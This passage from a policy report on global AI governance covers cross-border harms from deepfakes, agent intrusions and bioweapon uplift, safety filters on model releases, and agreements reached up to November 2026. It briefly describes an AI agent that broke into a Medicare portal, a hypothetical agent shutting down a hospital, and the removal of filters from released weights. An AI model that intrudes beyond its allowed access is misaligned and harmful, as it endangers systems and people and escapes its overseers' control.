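The rule has a gap for deepfakes. When a stranger abroad makes a sexual image of a woman in Jakarta, Indonesia can't prevent it with local rules. But one fake image falls far below any threshold for severe harm, so the state where the developer is based doesn't have to count her. A regulator could narrow the gap by adding up the victims, since a service that produces thousands of such images a day does serious harm even if no single image does. Governments could also agree on shared technical standards. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes a worldwide network for tracing AI-generated content, with common databases. This might help a platform in Singapore recognise and remove a picture that originated in Canada, but it wouldn't help with the people who had already seen it.

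**A cyber intrusion.** An agent's break-in is uncontained, but at first nobody knows how severe it will be. The agent in the Medicare portal damaged nothing, but another with the same access might have deleted everything. A rule that applied only after severe damage would take effect too late, so the rule has to depend on what the agent was able to do.

Notification helps a great deal, and a treaty already provides some of the other cooperation governments need. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which include the United States and Australia but not China, help one another collect evidence and investigate computer crimes. However, the treaty was written for human criminals, and an accidental intrusion by an AI agent raises a different problem. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if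 an agent got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. Governments that spy through computers may also be reluctant to explain how an agent got in.

The rule is clearest when a model could help someone start an epidemic. The developer state should then consider the risk to people everywhere. Warning other governments is harder, because telling 190 of them exactly which safeguard fails would give them dangerous instructions that could leak from any of them. The developer state would have to send vaguer advice, such as which vaccines to stock and which DNA orders to check, while it worked on a repair. The same applies to an unpatched software flaw.

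The rule as a whole also has a problem, because one model can cause all four harms and the company makes a single decision to release it. A regulator can't use that decision to allow the model's medical advice while blocking its help with virology. It can instead apply the rule to safeguards. It would require a filter against biological weapons in every copy and let each country choose its own restrictions on medical advice. It would block the release only if the safeguards against severe uncontained harm failed.

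Releasing a model's weights undermines this division because anyone with a copy can remove the filter. A developer state that wants the release can also label a harm as contained when it isn't. Affected states would need the right to dispute that label before the release, which they lack under present law.

### What governments had agreed by 20 November 2026

The UN's scientific panel on AI originated in the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024, according to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the 40-expert panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. By September 2026 the panel had issued its first thematic brief. UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited outside experts, including people from frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to contribute to the panel's work,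 according to the Egyptian site El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Both bodies have the widest possible membership, but they have no power over any company and don't cover military AI. They probably most help people in countries without their own testing institute, because they give officials there an assessment of the dangers that doesn't come from a company selling the model.

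On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). At its launch it had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The signatories want companies to accept compulsory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

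The appeal sets no limit on whom these measures should protect, and its demand for evaluation in every region is aimed at people whom national testing bodies tend to overlook. But it is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that it specifies no thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. Finnish president Alexander Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a UN agency but wanted to keep other options open, while Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the subject, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation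 of AI.

The two main developer states have made more progress with each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, although their Washington summit produced no formal AI agreement. In November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

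The public terms of the U.S.-China channel don't define an incident or specify who will staff the channel or what must happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent describes the dialogue as a way to protect both states. People elsewhere would also benefit if an early call stopped an epidemic or kept an accident from turning into a war. But the published terms wouldn't require Washington or Beijing to tell Kenya if an American AI agent shut down a hospital in Nairobi.
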